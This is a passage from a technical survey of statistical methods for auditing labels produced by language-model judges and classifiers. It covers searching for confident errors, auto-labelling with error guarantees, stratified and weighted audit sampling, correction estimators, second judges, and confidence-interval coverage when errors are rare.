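Early work called confident mistakes "unknown unknowns" because the model's output gives no sign of them. *Beat the Machine* (Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, 2011) described a system that paid people to find such mistakes in two classifiers, which flagged web pages with hate speech or adult content so that advertisers could avoid them. Random checks would have been slow because fewer than 0.1% of web pages contain hate speech. If a classifier correctly labels 95% of hateful pages and 95% of other pages, a person has to check about 20,000 random pages to find one hateful page that it missed.

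Workers on a crowdsourcing site instead submitted pages that they expected the classifier to get wrong. In the first version, they waited up to a few hours to learn whether a page had succeeded. The researchers then showed the classifier's verdict at once, but workers mostly sent harmless pages that the classifier had flagged, because these were easier to find. Some also cheated by disputing correct verdicts. The final version also set a separate task for each direction of error and paid more for more confident mistakes, up to 50 cents. Trusted reviewers confirmed the errors.

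The researchers compared the game with a standard quality check, which drew equal numbers of pages from equal-width confidence ranges. For hate speech, 27% of the workers' submissions were errors, compared with 9% of the pages in the standard check. For adult content, the rates were over 25% and 16%. These rates are not quite comparable, because workers saw the classifier's verdict before submitting and could discard pages it got right. But a quarter of the errors from the game were pages that the classifier had passed as harmless with 100% confidence, while the standard check mostly found errors close to the classifier's decision threshold.

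The errors also followed patterns. A model trained on some of the pages from the game classified the others fairly well, but it did poorly on the errors from the standard check. The workers had apparently found types of pages that the classifier misjudged.

### Searching group by group

*Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) automates the search for errors within a fixed set of confident predictions. The method assumes that confident errors cluster and that the available features can tell the clusters apart. It groups predictions with similar features and similar confidence, then treats choosing among the groups as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler choosing between slot machines with unknown payouts. Here, each error found counts as a payout, minus a small penalty for the expert's time.

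After one check in every group, the algorithm always moves to the group with the highest value of

*ūᵢ* + √(2 log *M*/*Mᵢ*),

where *ūᵢ* is the average payout from group *i* so far, *Mᵢ* the number of checks there and *M* the number of checks overall. The second term is large for groups with few checks, so a little bad luck does not rule a group out. The averages and counts give less weight to older checks in a group, because every check changes the share of errors among the labels that remain there.

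In one test, the researchers trained a classifier only on black dogs and on cats of other colours, so it mistook white and brown dogs for cats. Their bandit algorithm repeatedly checked groups of white chihuahuas and brown dogs and rarely checked white cats. Across four datasets, the grouping concentrated the errors more than random groups of the same sizes did. Their algorithm came closest to a perfect search on three of the datasets, and a standard bandit algorithm did slightly better on the other.

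These conditions favoured the algorithm. The researchers had built flaws into most of the training sets, counted any score above 65% as confident, and let the algorithm check 20% of the items, which would be 16,000 checks in the example pool's high-confidence group. With a small budget, the algorithm may not get past the exploration stage. Suppose that group splits into 100 clusters of 800 labels, and one cluster has an error rate of 10%, so it contains 80 of the 400 errors. Ten checks per cluster would use 1,000 checks and find, on average, one error in the bad cluster and four scattered over the others, too few to reliably identify the bad one. People with a hunch about where to look can shorten this stage, and *Contradict the Machine* (Vandenhof and Law, 2019) proposed a hybrid of crowd search and a bandit algorithm.

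### Searches for language-model judges

*Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that starts from known errors. It trains a small classifier to recognise items that share a pattern of error, and asks an annotator about the items the classifier is least sure of. The researchers tested it on online comments, using the internal activations of Llama 3.1 8B as features. For comments that had drawn "disagree" reactions, the classifier reached 85.8% accuracy after receiving answers on 250 of about 12,500 comments. Groups defined by identity, such as comments about women or Christians, were easier to learn than groups defined by readers' reactions. The researchers used existing categories, so the experiment tested how well the method recognises members of a category, not whether it finds new kinds of error.

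If such a method works on a judge's errors, correcting the confident ones can take far fewer checks. Suppose one audited label reveals a flaw, and the classifier picks out 500 similar labels, of which 80 are wrong. A reviewer would find an error in about every six of these labels, compared with one in every 200 across the high-confidence group.

Another approach is to run a second judge over the accepted labels and have experts check the disagreements. If the second judge disagrees with 5% of the 400 confidently wrong labels and 0.5% of the 79,600 correct ones, the experts check 418 labels and find 20 errors. That is about ten times as many errors per label checked as random sampling would find, but 380 errors remain.

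An overlap that large is realistic. In the study by Rao and Callison-Burch, three other models judged Jev's most confident errors, and only 4% of their verdicts differed from Jev's. Even if each differing verdict had been on a different error, checking every disagreement would have found only about 12% of those errors. The other judges also repeated 86.5% of the most confident errors made by Perplexity's Decider, a second model of the same type, compared with about 48% expected if errors were independent. More expensive models from the same companies repeated these errors too.

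Adding more judges helps less than it would if their errors were independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. By the usual formula for equally correlated measurements, ten such judges provide about as much information as 3.5 independent ones (10/(1 + 9 × 0.21)).

### Keeping a random audit beside the search

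The hits from a search can't be counted in the error rate because their chance of selection is unknown, as it is for labels that an expert picks by hand. A bandit draws at random within each group, but its earlier results decide how often it returns to that group, so the error rate recorded for a group is too low on average. Pooling a pilot with later audits lowers the estimate for the same reason. The hit rate of the whole search, though, is usually far above the pool's error rate.

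The owner can avoid both problems by drawing a random audit sample from the whole pool before the search begins and giving the search its own budget. If the search reaches a label in the audit sample, the verdict on that label still counts in the audit with its usual weight. Everything else the search finds counts only as a correction.

The owner can then also use the audit to track the repairs. If the audit estimates *T̂* errors in the original pool and experts have since corrected *K* of them, the estimated number left is *T̂* − *K*. The owner knows *K* exactly, so this estimate is unbiased and has the same standard error as *T̂*, even if the audit's own findings guided the search. Under proportional allocation, auditing 1,000 labels from the example pool gives an average estimate of 2,000 errors, with a standard error of about 420. After 1,000 corrections, the average estimate is 1,000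 and the standard error is still about 420. Once the repairs have removed most of the errors, the owner needs a new random sample.

### Starting with the least confident labels

For repair, the natural order is from the least confident label upwards. In the example pool, it gives these results on average:

| Labels checked, least confident first | Errors corrected | Error rate afterwards | Confidently wrong share of remaining errors |
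|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.0% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 200 | 1.8% | 22% |
| 5,000 | 1,000 | 1.0% | 40% |
| 20,000 | 1,600 | 0.4% | 100% |
| 60,000 | 1,800 | 0.2% | 100% |

No other order of checking these groups removes errors faster, but the first 20,000 checks leave all 400 confidently wrong labels in place. This order is acceptable for an owner who only wants an error rate of 1%, but not for one who is particularly worried about confident errors.

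Sending doubtful labels to another judge is cheaper than sending them to an expert, but it helps little. Rao and Callison-Burch tried this with Jev as the first judge. Even with thresholds chosen in hindsight, the combination beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 percentage points.

The owner doesn't know the last two columns of the table in advance, so a repair needs a rule for when to stop.

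### Threshold-based auto-labelling

An early rule of this kind came from commercial labelling services, and *Promises and Pitfalls of Threshold-based Auto-labeling* (Vishwakarma, Lin and colleagues, 2023) gave the first theoretical analysis of it. The system trains a model on a few human-labelled items and tests it on a validation set, a separate random sample that also has human labels. It finds the lowest confidence threshold above which the estimated error rate, plus a safety margin, stays within the target. It accepts the model's labels above that threshold, buys human labels for some of the remaining items, retrains the model and repeats.

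Even a poor model can label a lot of data if the system accepts only the labels from its reliable regions in each round. In one example, the two classes formed concentric circles, and any straight-line classifier was wrong about half the time. The system still labelled almost all the points with an error rate below 1%.

The drawback is that the validation set must grow roughly with the inverse square of the target error rate. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, the target was 10%. With 10,000 validation labels and no safety margin, 13.4% of the accepted labels were wrong. Adding a margin reduced this to 9.0% but cut the share of images labelled automatically from 44% to 32%. With 2,000 validation labels, the system accepted no labels.

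### Probably approximately correct labels

Candès and colleagues gave a simpler procedure for a model that already exists. It guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − α, no more than a share ε of the final dataset is wrong. The owner chooses both numbers. Let a label's uncertainty be any score that should be higher for less reliable labels, such as one minus the confidence, and let *L*(*u*) be the share of all labels that are wrong and have uncertainty of at most *u*. The procedure has four steps:

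1. Experts label a random sample of the whole dataset. The chances of selection may be unequal if the estimate weights for them.
2. For each possible threshold *u*, the owner uses the sample to calculate an upper confidence bound on *L*(*u*), a figure that is too low with probability at most α.
3. The owner finds the smallest *u* at which this bound exceeds ε.
4. Experts label every item with that uncertainty or more. The model's labels stand for the rest.

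The chance of a mistake does not accumulate across the many thresholds the procedure tries, because *L*(*u*) can only rise with *u*. Let *u*\* be the first uncertainty at which the true *L*(*u*) exceeds ε. The final dataset can have too many errors only if the chosen threshold lies above *u*\*, which requires the bound at *u*\* to be below the true value. Because *u*\* is a single fixed point, the probability of this is at most α. The proof does not depend on the quality of the scores, so bad scores only create more work for the experts.

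On the three text datasets labelled by GPT-4o, with ε and α both at 5%, the procedure let the experts skip 14% to 28% of the labels. In 95% of runs, the share of wrong labels was at most 3.8% to 4.6%, depending on the dataset. Choosing between GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet for each article raised the share skipped on the media bias dataset from 14% to 42%. Newer models would probably let the experts skip more.

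The number of labels experts have to check for the guarantee depends on the first sample. Suppose the owner of the example pool wants an error rate of at most 1% with 95% probability. Checking the 5,000 low-confidence labels would be enough, but the owner can't know that. In a random sample of 1,000, the upper bound stays below 1% only if there are four errors or fewer, so the threshold falls at the fifth error, counting from the most confident label. If errors are spread evenly within each group, experts typically have to check about 18,000 labels. In 37% of samples, the threshold falls inside the high-confidence group and they have to check more than 20,000. A first sample of 5,000 reduces the typical number to about 10,700 and the total, including the sample, from about 19,100 to 15,100. With either sample size, nearly all the remaining errors are usually in the high and middle groups,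 including most of the 400 confident ones.

The guarantee limits the error rate over the whole dataset, including expert labels, which count as correct, so the error rate among the accepted labels can be much higher than ε. On the three text datasets, an overall error near the limit meant that roughly 15% to 30% of the accepted labels were wrong. *Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that controls the error rate among the accepted labels instead. It accepts a new label if it is more certain than nearly all the known mistakes in a random calibration sample. On hard mathematics problems with a target of 5%, 4.7% of the accepted answers were wrong, compared with 11.3% for a competing method. This guarantee holds on average over samples, so a single run can exceed the target.

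### Selective auditing

Many pipelines have to decide about each label as it arrives. Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, adjust the threshold during the process. An expert audits every label with confidence below the current threshold, and each label above it with a small spot-check probability γ. The aim is that no more than a share α of the judge's errors escape audit. (This α is a share of errors, not a failure probability.)

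Only an audited error moves the threshold. If the label's chance of audit was π, the threshold changes by

η(1 − π − α)/π,

where η is a step size. An error below the threshold had π = 1, so it lowers the threshold by ηα. An error caught in a spot check raises it much more, because it represents about 1/γ errors above the threshold. The threshold can't drift far in either direction, so the rises and falls must nearly cancel, and this keeps the share of escaped errors near α. The researchers proved that the expected number of escaped errors, divided by the expected number of all errors *E*, differs from α by at most

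(1/η + 1/γ)/*E*.

This holds for any confidence scores, even if the judge changes over time, but it assumes that the expert is always right.

The researchers tested three versions on four labelling tasks: the political leaning of news articles, the stance of texts on climate change, and two sets of photographs, ImageNet and ImageNet-V2. The share of escaped errors was generally close to the target. A more complex algorithm, designed to audit as little as possible, saved the most expert work on all four tasks and often came close to the best fixed threshold chosen in hindsight, but it let slightly too many errors through on ImageNet. A version that recalibrated the confidence scores saved less, and the simple rule saved the least.

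The guarantee is weak when errors are rare. Suppose the owner of the example pool sets α to 20%, which allows all 400 confidently wrong labels to escape, and spot-checks 1% of the labels above the threshold. With a step size of 0.05, the share of errors that escape can differ from the target by up to 6 percentage points. But a single error found in a spot check would raise the threshold by almost 4, even though confidence cannot exceed 1. The expert would then have to audit every label until the threshold came back down, which would take nearly 400 more errors, or about 20,000 labels. A step size of 0.001 avoids these swings but increases the possible deviation to 55 percentage points.

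A variant limits escaped errors as a share of all labels. That share can exceed the limit by up to (1/η + 1/γ) divided by the number of labels. For the smaller step size, this is 1.1 points in this pool and 0.11 points in a stream of a million labels, so the variant suits long streams better than a single pool of this size.

The spot checks also provide the random audit that a search lacks. The system sets each label's chance of audit before the draw, so the Horvitz–Thompson estimate stays unbiased even as the threshold changes. If experts audit every label outside the high-confidence group and 1% of those inside it, the roughly 800 spot checks find about four confident errors, and the estimated error rate of the original pool has a standard error of 0.2 percentage points.

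## Selecting single items by confidence and correcting with the judge's score

Within a stratum, every label has the same chance of audit, although the judge's scores usually differ. An owner can instead use the scores to give each label its own inclusion probability. After the audit, the owner can also use the scores to correct the estimate if the sample happens to contain too many or too few doubtful labels. Both methods can make the estimate more precise, but often only slightly if the audit already uses the scores to form strata.

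### The best probability for each label

Suppose the pipeline selects each label independently with probability π*ᵢ*, and these probabilities add up to *n*, the planned number of audits. The Horvitz–Thompson estimate then has variance

(1/*N*²) Σ *yᵢ*(1/π*ᵢ* − 1) (all labels).

Only wrong labels contribute, because *yᵢ* is 0 for the others. The owner doesn't know which labels are wrong, so *yᵢ* has to give way to its expected value *qᵢ*, the chance that label *i* is wrong given everything known before the audit. Minimising Σ *qᵢ*/π*ᵢ* with a fixed sum of probabilities is the same kind of problem as Neyman's. The Lagrange condition is *qᵢ*/π*ᵢ*² = λ, which gives

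π*ᵢ* = *n*√*qᵢ*/Σ √*qⱼ*,

where the sum runs over all labels *j*.

This is a special case of a rule that makes each probability proportional to the square root of the expected squared error, where the error is the difference between the expert's score and a prediction of it. Accepting a label amounts to predicting a score of 0, so the squared error is *yᵢ* and its expected value is *qᵢ*.

If all the labels within each group of the example pool are equally likely to be wrong, the rule audits labels in the three groups with probabilities of about 0.65%, 1.8% and 4.1%, which gives 519, 275 and 205 audits on average. The standard error is 0.34 percentage points, slightly above the 0.33 of Neyman allocation, because the number of audits in each group varies by chance. Giving each label its own probability is therefore worthwhile only if the scores distinguish reliable labels from unreliable ones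 within the groups.

### When a very confident label is wrong

A simpler rule makes each label's audit probability proportional to one minus its confidence. If the scores in the example pool imply 2,000 errors in total and the budget is 1,000 audits, each label's audit probability is half its implied chance of error. A label scored 0.999 then has an audit probability of 0.0005 and a weight of 2,000. If the expert audits it and finds it wrong, it adds 2,000 errors, or 2 percentage points, to the estimate.

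Suppose 10,000 labels have this score and 1% of them are wrong, ten times as many as the score implies. The audit includes about five of these labels. In 95% of audits, none of the 100 errors is sampled, and the estimate is slightly too low. Most of the other audits include one error, which roughly doubles the estimated error rate. These labels alone contribute 0.45 points to the standard error, about as much as the whole pool does in a simple random audit.

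The simple rule is a poor choice even when the scores are accurate, because putting the audits where the errors are is no more precise than a simple random audit, for single labels as well as for strata. The square-root rule is safer because it would give the label scored 0.999 a selection probability of roughly 0.003, so finding that label wrong would add about a third of a point.

Strata limit the damage from extreme scores because the quota depends on the group's average score, so a label scored 0.99999 has the same weight as every other label in its group. When each label has its own audit probability, the owner needs to set a minimum. In the example pool, a minimum of half the average probability keeps every weight at or below 200, so no single error adds more than 0.2 points to the estimate.

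### Daily sampling at Pinterest

Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe a system that has selected single items by score every day for over a year. Pinterest uses it to estimate what share of views goes to content that breaks a given policy. Each item gets the sampling weight

views × (risk score^γ + ε),

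where the risk score comes from the models that enforce the policies, γ controls how strongly it affects selection, and ε is a small floor. Pinterest sets γ to 1. Items without a score get a stand-in, such as the day's median, so that new content can enter the sample.

The system samples a fixed number of items from a stream of tens of millions. For each item, it draws a random number *U* between 0 and 1, divides −log *U* by the item's weight, and keeps the items with the smallest results. To compute the estimate, it divides each sampled item's views by the item's probability of selection, as in Hájek's method. For three policies, samples drawn with the risk score contained 6 to 11.4 times as many violations as samples of the same size drawn by views alone.

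The researchers tested values of γ in a simulation with 300,000 items, of which 0.5% broke the policy. With 10,000 labels, raising γ from 0 to 1 narrowed the range of the estimates by about 46%. Raising it to 2 narrowed the range by about another 15%, but at 4 the range was 2.9 times as wide as at 1. For accurate probabilities, the square-root rule corresponds to a γ of one half. The best value in the simulation was higher because the simulated scores were not probabilities, and harmless items had an average score of 0.2.

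Kish's effective sample size was again a poor guide to precision. At a γ of 2 it was only 8% of the actual sample, although the estimates were more precise than at a γ of 1. When the researchers made the risk scores much less informative, the range widened by 63% but Kish's measure hardly changed. The bias stayed below 0.3% of the true value, because the weights came from the actual probabilities of selection. Because Kish's measure is a poor guide, Pinterest also monitors the number of violations in each sample.

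A language model labels the sampled items, so the weights can't remove its mistakes. If 0.1% of views go to violating content and the model wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, about half of the violations it reports are false. Pinterest has people label a random part of each sample to measure the model's error rates. It applies the same correction as for a fallible expert when the false-alarm rate exceeds about a tenth of the measured rate.

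A few items with large weights can also dominate a day's estimate. When the system signals an unusual change, the team relabels the sample and sends the violations that most affect the estimate to experts. If the experts confirm that the model is biased, the team measures the model's error rates again and corrects the estimates for the affected days.

### Correcting the estimate with the scores

Let *uᵢ* again be the chance of error that the judge's score implies. The difference estimator starts from the error rate implied by all the scores and adds the average gap between expert and judge, which it estimates from the audit:

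p̂ = (1/*N*) Σ *uᵢ* (all labels) + (1/*N*) Σ (*yᵢ* − *uᵢ*)/π*ᵢ* (audited labels).

Suppose the scores imply an error rate of 1.2% for the whole pool. In a simple random audit of 1,000 labels, the expert finds that 2.0% are wrong, while the scores of those labels imply 1.3%. Adding the difference of 0.7 points to the pool's 1.2% gives a corrected estimate of 1.9%. This is lower than the audit's 2.0% because the correction adjusts for the sample having a slightly larger share of doubtful labels than the pool.

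The estimate stays unbiased however bad the scores are, because the second sum has expected value Σ (*yᵢ* − *uᵢ*) and the scores cancel. The precision now depends on how much the gaps vary, so the correction helps when the scores track the errors.

Scores on the wrong scale can make the estimate less precise. Suppose an underconfident judge's scores imply error rates of 2%, 20% and 50% for the three groups of the example pool, when the true rates are 0.5%, 4% and 20%. In a simple random audit, the full correction raises the variance by 21%. Multiplying every *uᵢ* by 0.35 before the correction would instead lower the variance by 9%.

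Prediction-powered inference (PPI), introduced in 2023, builds on the full correction. A later version, PPI++, estimates the multiplier from the audited labels. StratPPI, by Fisch and colleagues, allows the multiplier to differ between strata. With few audits, the uncertainty in the estimated multipliers can cancel the gain.

The correction also changes the best quotas. Mozer and colleagues proved that the corrected estimate is most precise when each quota is proportional to the stratum's size times the standard deviation of the gap between human and machine scores within it. If the machine is always wrong by the same amount in a stratum, a few human labels are enough to measure the error.

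The simulations covered 810 combinations of human-labelling budget, machine accuracy and error pattern, each with 1,000 documents in four strata. Stratification helped most when the machine's average error differed between strata. Setting the quotas by the standard deviation of the gap helped when that standard deviation also differed between strata, especially with small budgets and weak predictions. The extra gain over proportional quotas was usually modest, and it was an upper limit because the quotas used the true standard deviations.

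### Correction after stratification

Stratification and correction often remove the same variance. Suppose the owner of the example pool runs a simple random audit and uses each group's true error rate as the prediction for its labels. The correction then removes 9.5% of the variance, as much as proportional allocation over the three groups does. If the owner has already stratified this way, the correction removes nothing more, because the prediction is constant within each stratum.

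Liu and colleagues measured this overlap in their samples from ten proportional score bins. They calculated the best possible multiplier for each bin from the complete human labels. Even with these multipliers, the correction reduced the mean squared error by only 1.00% to 5.27%.

Multipliers fitted to the sampled labels did worse. The next table shows the results for the eight comparisons on preference data. Each row compares corrected and uncorrected estimates that use the same bins, so a ratio below 1 means the correction helped. The second column gives results for a separate multiplier fitted in each bin, and the third for one straight-line calibration fitted in each natural group of items, such as a task type.

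| Score bins per group | Error ratio, separate multipliers | Error ratio, shared calibration |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no score strata) | 0.62 to 0.95 | 0.62 to 0.95 |
| 5 | 1.00 to 1.02 | 0.98 to 1.00 |
| 10 | 1.03 to 1.09 | 0.99 to 1.01 |

Without score strata, the correction reduced the error by up to 38%. With ten bins, it barely changed the error or slightly increased it. Two more flexible calibration curves showed the same pattern.

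Correction also did not make up for bad quotas. A fitted correction made no difference to the error for Post + reranking, the question-answering system on which score-based quotas did worst.

Correction is most useful when the owner can't stratify by score, for instance because someone drew the audit sample before the scores existed. It can also help when a new predictor becomes available after the audit, or when the audit is so small that the owner can form only two or three strata.

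### Active inference and robust sampling

Tijana Zrnic and Emmanuel Candès combined unequal probabilities with the correction in 2024, under the name active statistical inference. The estimate is the difference estimator above, and the sampling favours items on which the prediction is likely to be far from the human label. For a fixed pool with independent selection, the variance is

(1/*N*²) Σ (*yᵢ* − *uᵢ*)²(1/π*ᵢ* − 1) (all labels),

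so the best probabilities are proportional to the root of the expected value of (*yᵢ* − *uᵢ*)². If *uᵢ* is the true chance of error, this root is √(*uᵢ*(1 − *uᵢ*)), which is almost the same as √*uᵢ* when errors are rare. In the example pool, the correction lowers the standard error of the square-root design only from 0.34 to 0.33 points.

A large error on an item with a small sampling probability can inflate this variance, so Li and colleagues mix active with uniform sampling. Their robust sampling chooses probabilities along a path between the active and uniform ones, keeping the expected number of labels constant. The simplest path averages the two probabilities. They recommend a rescaled weighted geometric average, which worked best in their comparison on survey data. If the active probabilities are proportional to one minus the confidence, the midpoint of the geometric path is the square-root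 rule.

In large samples with good estimates of the errors, robust sampling does at least as well as either end of the path, and strictly better if a unique best point lies between them. If the owner uses the same estimates to set the active probabilities and to choose the point on the path, the calculation always selects fully active sampling, even when the estimates are poor, because those probabilities are optimal for the estimated errors. The method's worst-case safeguard avoids this problem.

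Besides the survey on approval of a presidential candidate, the researchers tested the method on four datasets:

- census data from California on age and income
- news articles labelled by political leaning
- online requests labelled by politeness
- headlines labelled as misinformation or not

For the three text datasets, GPT-4o supplied the predictions and confidence scores, and active sampling selected items with probability proportional to one minus GPT-4o's confidence. This often gave very imprecise estimates. Robust sampling was essentially never worse than active or uniform sampling, and sometimes much better than both. In a simulated example where the error estimates were too low for some items and too high for others, 1,400 labels from active sampling gave the same precision as 1,213 uniformly sampled labels, while 1,400 from robust sampling gave the same precision as 1,491.

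Uniform sampling is a weak baseline because an owner who has scores can stratify by them. Liu and colleagues adapted robust sampling to the 19 question-answering systems, with a planned budget of 250 labels for each. On 18 systems, it had a lower mean squared error than a uniform version with the same pilot and correction. But it beat the plain weighted average from ten proportional score strata on only four systems. A version of active inference with a strict limit on the number of labels beat that average on seven.

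Robust sampling also used more labels than planned in about 48% of runs, because it controls only the expected number. The counts of four and seven stayed the same when the researchers gave the stratified estimate as many labels as each active run had used, so the comparison didn't depend on this. In the example pool, selecting labels independently would typically result in about 31 more or fewer than the planned 1,000 audits. An owner with a strict budget needs a method that draws a fixed number, such as Pinterest's.

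These comparisons concern average human verdicts, so they don't rule out larger gains for rare errors. They suggest that anyone proposing a separate selection probability for each item should compare that method with a stratified audit that uses the same scores.

### A second judge in place of most audits

A second automated judge can instead check all the accepted labels, while the expert only measures how often that judge is wrong. Let *s* be the chance that the second judge rejects a wrong label, *a* the chance that it rejects a right one, and *r* the share of labels it rejects. The correction for a fallible expert then gives the error rate.

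Choi and colleagues worked out when this saves expert time. If the expert checks *n*₁ wrong labels and *n*₀ right ones to measure *s* and *a*, and the second judge checks *M* labels, the estimate has variance of about

(1/(*s* − *a*)²) × (*r*(1 − *r*)/*M* + *p*²*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*₁ + (1 − *p*)²*a*(1 − *a*)/*n*₀).

More automated verdicts shrink only the first term. With unlimited verdicts and the best mix of right and wrong labels for the expert, the ratio of audits in a simple random design to audits in this one is

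*p*(1 − *p*)(*s* − *a*)²/(*p*√(*s*(1 − *s*)) + (1 − *p*)√(*a*(1 − *a*)))².

The plan saves audits if the ratio exceeds 1. This test is optimistic because it ignores the work of finding enough wrong labels for the expert to check, and because it compares the plan with a simple random audit rather than a stratified one, which would be a stronger baseline.

The researchers had eight models check each other's answers, in 56 pairings on each benchmark. Only six pairings passed the test on MMLU-Pro, and none did on MMMU-Pro. The best ratio was 1.45, for GPT-5.5 checking Llama 3.1 8B. Claude Sonnet 5 was right in 84% of its verdicts on GPT-5.5's answers, but its ratio was 0.25, so using it would take four times as many expert labels as a simple random audit. A judge's accuracy can be misleading here because GPT-5.5 answered about 81% of the questions correctly, so a judge that accepted every answer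 would be right about 81% of the time and provide no information.

According to the researchers' formula for total cost, a second judge that catches 90% of the errors in the example pool and rejects 1% of the correct labels saves money only if each automated verdict costs less than about 1/60 as much as an audit.

A second judge can help more in other roles. The next table shows how many audits each method needs for a standard error of 0.44 points in the example pool, where simple random sampling needs 1,000. The second judge checks every label and wrongly rejects 1% of the correct ones. The first two methods audit randomly chosen labels. The third puts rejected and accepted labels in separate strata, with ideal Neyman quotas.

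| Use of the second judge | Audits if it catches 90% of errors | Audits if it catches 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Measure its error rates and apply the formula | 740 | 8,400 |
| Correct the estimate, with the best multiplier | 430 | 890 |
| Form two strata | 170 | 790 |

The first method performs badly because it uses the audits only to measure the judge and ignores the share of audited labels that are wrong, which is an estimate of the error rate. The other two methods use that share directly. With the best multiplier, the correction is at least as precise as a simple random audit.

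The right-hand column is probably closer to reality, since models tend to repeat each other's confident errors. In that case, using a weak second judge to form strata can still reduce the number of audits needed, but it can't replace audits.

### Audits when every judge fails on the same items

Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*, tested what happens when several judges fail together. Their method handles items one at a time as they arrive. It starts by auditing items with equal probability, then uses the human labels collected so far to predict each new item's human label and that label's standard deviation. It then audits each item with probability proportional to this standard deviation, with a fixed minimum. The method also learns how strongly to use the predictions to correct the estimate.

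In the simulations, three judges scored 10,000 items, and people labelled about a fifth of them. In one test, the researchers reversed the judges' response to a hidden factor on about 8% of the items, so all three tended to err in the same direction on those items. The method's intervals still contained the true average at least as often as their stated confidence level, and the method needed fewer human labels than competing methods. Both results also held when all the judges were biased upwards and when their errors had a correlation of 0.82.

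The intervals stay valid because, like the weighted estimates, they rely on random draws with known probabilities and not on the judges' quality. A shared failure can still make the estimate less precise. If every judge is confident about the items they get wrong, those items may get the lowest allowed chance of audit, and that floor determines how much each error there can move the estimate. In the example pool, a floor of 0.2% would limit the effect of one error to about half a point.

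The researchers also compared ways of choosing items in the basic simulation, without the shared failure. The learned rule needed about 10% fewer labels than uniform audits to reach the same precision. Auditing items on which the judges were, on average, uncertain did about as well as uniform audits, and auditing items on which they disagreed did markedly worse. Disagreement between judges can be a poor guide to how much the human labels vary.

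On Chatbot Arena, the method needed about 870 human labels to reach a target precision, compared with about 1,100 for a version of robust sampling. This is a useful reduction, but the method was not compared with a stratified audit, which robust sampling seldom beat in the experiments of Liu and colleagues. The average human label in the simulations was also 0.5, which leaves far more variation for the predictions to explain than there would be in a pool with 2% errors.

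## Confidence intervals when few errors are found

The standard errors given so far for the example pool were calculated from error rates that the owner doesn't know. After a real audit, the owner has to estimate the uncertainty from the same few errors used to estimate the error rate. The usual summary is a confidence interval, a range meant to contain the true rate in a stated share of samples, typically 95%. The share of samples in which it actually does is the interval's coverage. When errors are rare, coverage can fall far below the stated level.

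### The normal interval

Let *eₕ* be the error rate the expert finds in stratum *h*. The estimated variance of the weighted error rate is

V̂ = Σ *Wₕ*²*eₕ*(1 − *eₕ*)/(*nₕ* − 1),

and the usual 95% interval is p̂ ± 1.96√V̂. It relies on the estimate being roughly normally distributed and on V̂ being close to the true variance.

Suppose an audit of the example pool under Neyman allocation finds 3 errors among 533 high-confidence labels, 11 among 278 middle ones and 38 among 189 low ones. The estimate is 2.05% and the interval runs from 1.4% to 2.7%, which is reasonable. But if the error rate among high-confidence labels is 0.5%, an audit of 533 of them has a 7% chance of finding no errors. In that case, with the same results in the other two groups, the estimate is 1.6% and the interval runs from 1.2% to 2.0%, barely reaching the true rate. The high-confidence group holds 80% of the labels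 but now contributes nothing to the estimated variance.

Each error found in that group moves the estimate by 0.15 points and also widens the interval. A sample that happens to miss errors therefore gives an estimate that is too low and a margin that is too small. In this design, the normal interval covers the true rate in about 93% of samples, and nearly all the intervals that miss it are too low. The whole interval lies below the true rate in about 6% of samples, instead of the intended 2.5%.

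Coverage is much worse when the high-confidence group gets few audits. If that group gets 100 audits and the other two get 450 each, the expert finds no high-confidence errors in 61% of samples, and the nominal 95% interval covers the true error rate about 60% of the time.

For the high-confidence group alone, coverage also varies erratically with the true error rate. With 533 audits, coverage is 93% at a true rate of 0.5% but 83% at 0.6%, because at 0.6% a sample with one error also gives an interval entirely below the true rate. With three errors, the interval's lower limit is negative.

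Election auditors face the same problem when they compare paper ballots with a machine's reading of them, because nearly all the readings are correct. *Sequential Stratified Inference for the Mean* (Spertus, Sridhar and Stark, 2024) gives an example with two strata in which 99% of the values lie just above the average being tested and 1% are zero. With 50 draws from each stratum, there is a 37% chance of drawing no zeros. The estimated variance is then zero, and the standard test rejects a true hypothesis, which it should do at most 5% of the time.

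### Coverage on 19 question-answering systems

Liu and colleagues measured coverage for the 19 systems in AttributedQA, using 250 human labels per system and quotas learned from a pilot. They simulated 2,000 pilots per system and simulated the second round 20 times for each pilot. With Composite, the fixed-weight combination of the two rounds, nominal 95% intervals covered the true value in 85.0% to 93.0% of samples, depending on the system. Both the estimate and its estimated variance were unbiased.

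To find the cause of the low coverage, the researchers kept every estimate but replaced its estimated variance with the true variance, which they could calculate from the complete human labels. Coverage rose to between 94.0% and 95.2%, so the problem was mostly the width of the intervals. For every system, the average estimated variance was within 1% of the true variance, but the median was only 55% to 75% of it.

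An unbiased variance estimate can be too small most of the time. For example, when the expert audits 100 labels from the high-confidence group, the estimated variance is zero in 61% of samples. In another 30%, the expert finds one error and the estimate is twice the true variance. In the remaining 9%, it is about four times the true variance or more. The average of these estimates equals the true variance, but an owner with a single sample will probably get an interval that is too narrow.

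With pooling, which averages all the labels in a stratum and is biased after a pilot, coverage was only 75.2% to 91.2%. Computing the intervals with the true variance raised coverage to between 86.8% and 95.1%, and also subtracting the bias from each estimate raised it to between 94.7% and 95.2%. Bias shifts the interval away from the true value, so a bias of one standard error cuts coverage from 95% to 83% even if the interval has the right width.

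The most precise quotas in that study, which averaged the learned and score-only quotas, gave coverage of 88.1% to 93.5%, compared with 93.8% to 95.1% for score-only quotas. Fixed quotas can still give low coverage when samples are small. With 100 labels and quotas set from the automatic scores, coverage for Post + reranking was 85.5%.

### Exact limits for each stratum

The margin that Hoeffding's inequality guarantees, 4.3 percentage points for 1,000 proportional audits, is useless for a rate of 2%. Choi and colleagues rearrange the inequality into a budget: a margin of ε with failure probability δ requires

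Σ *Wₕ*²/*nₕ* ≤ 2ε²/log(2/δ).

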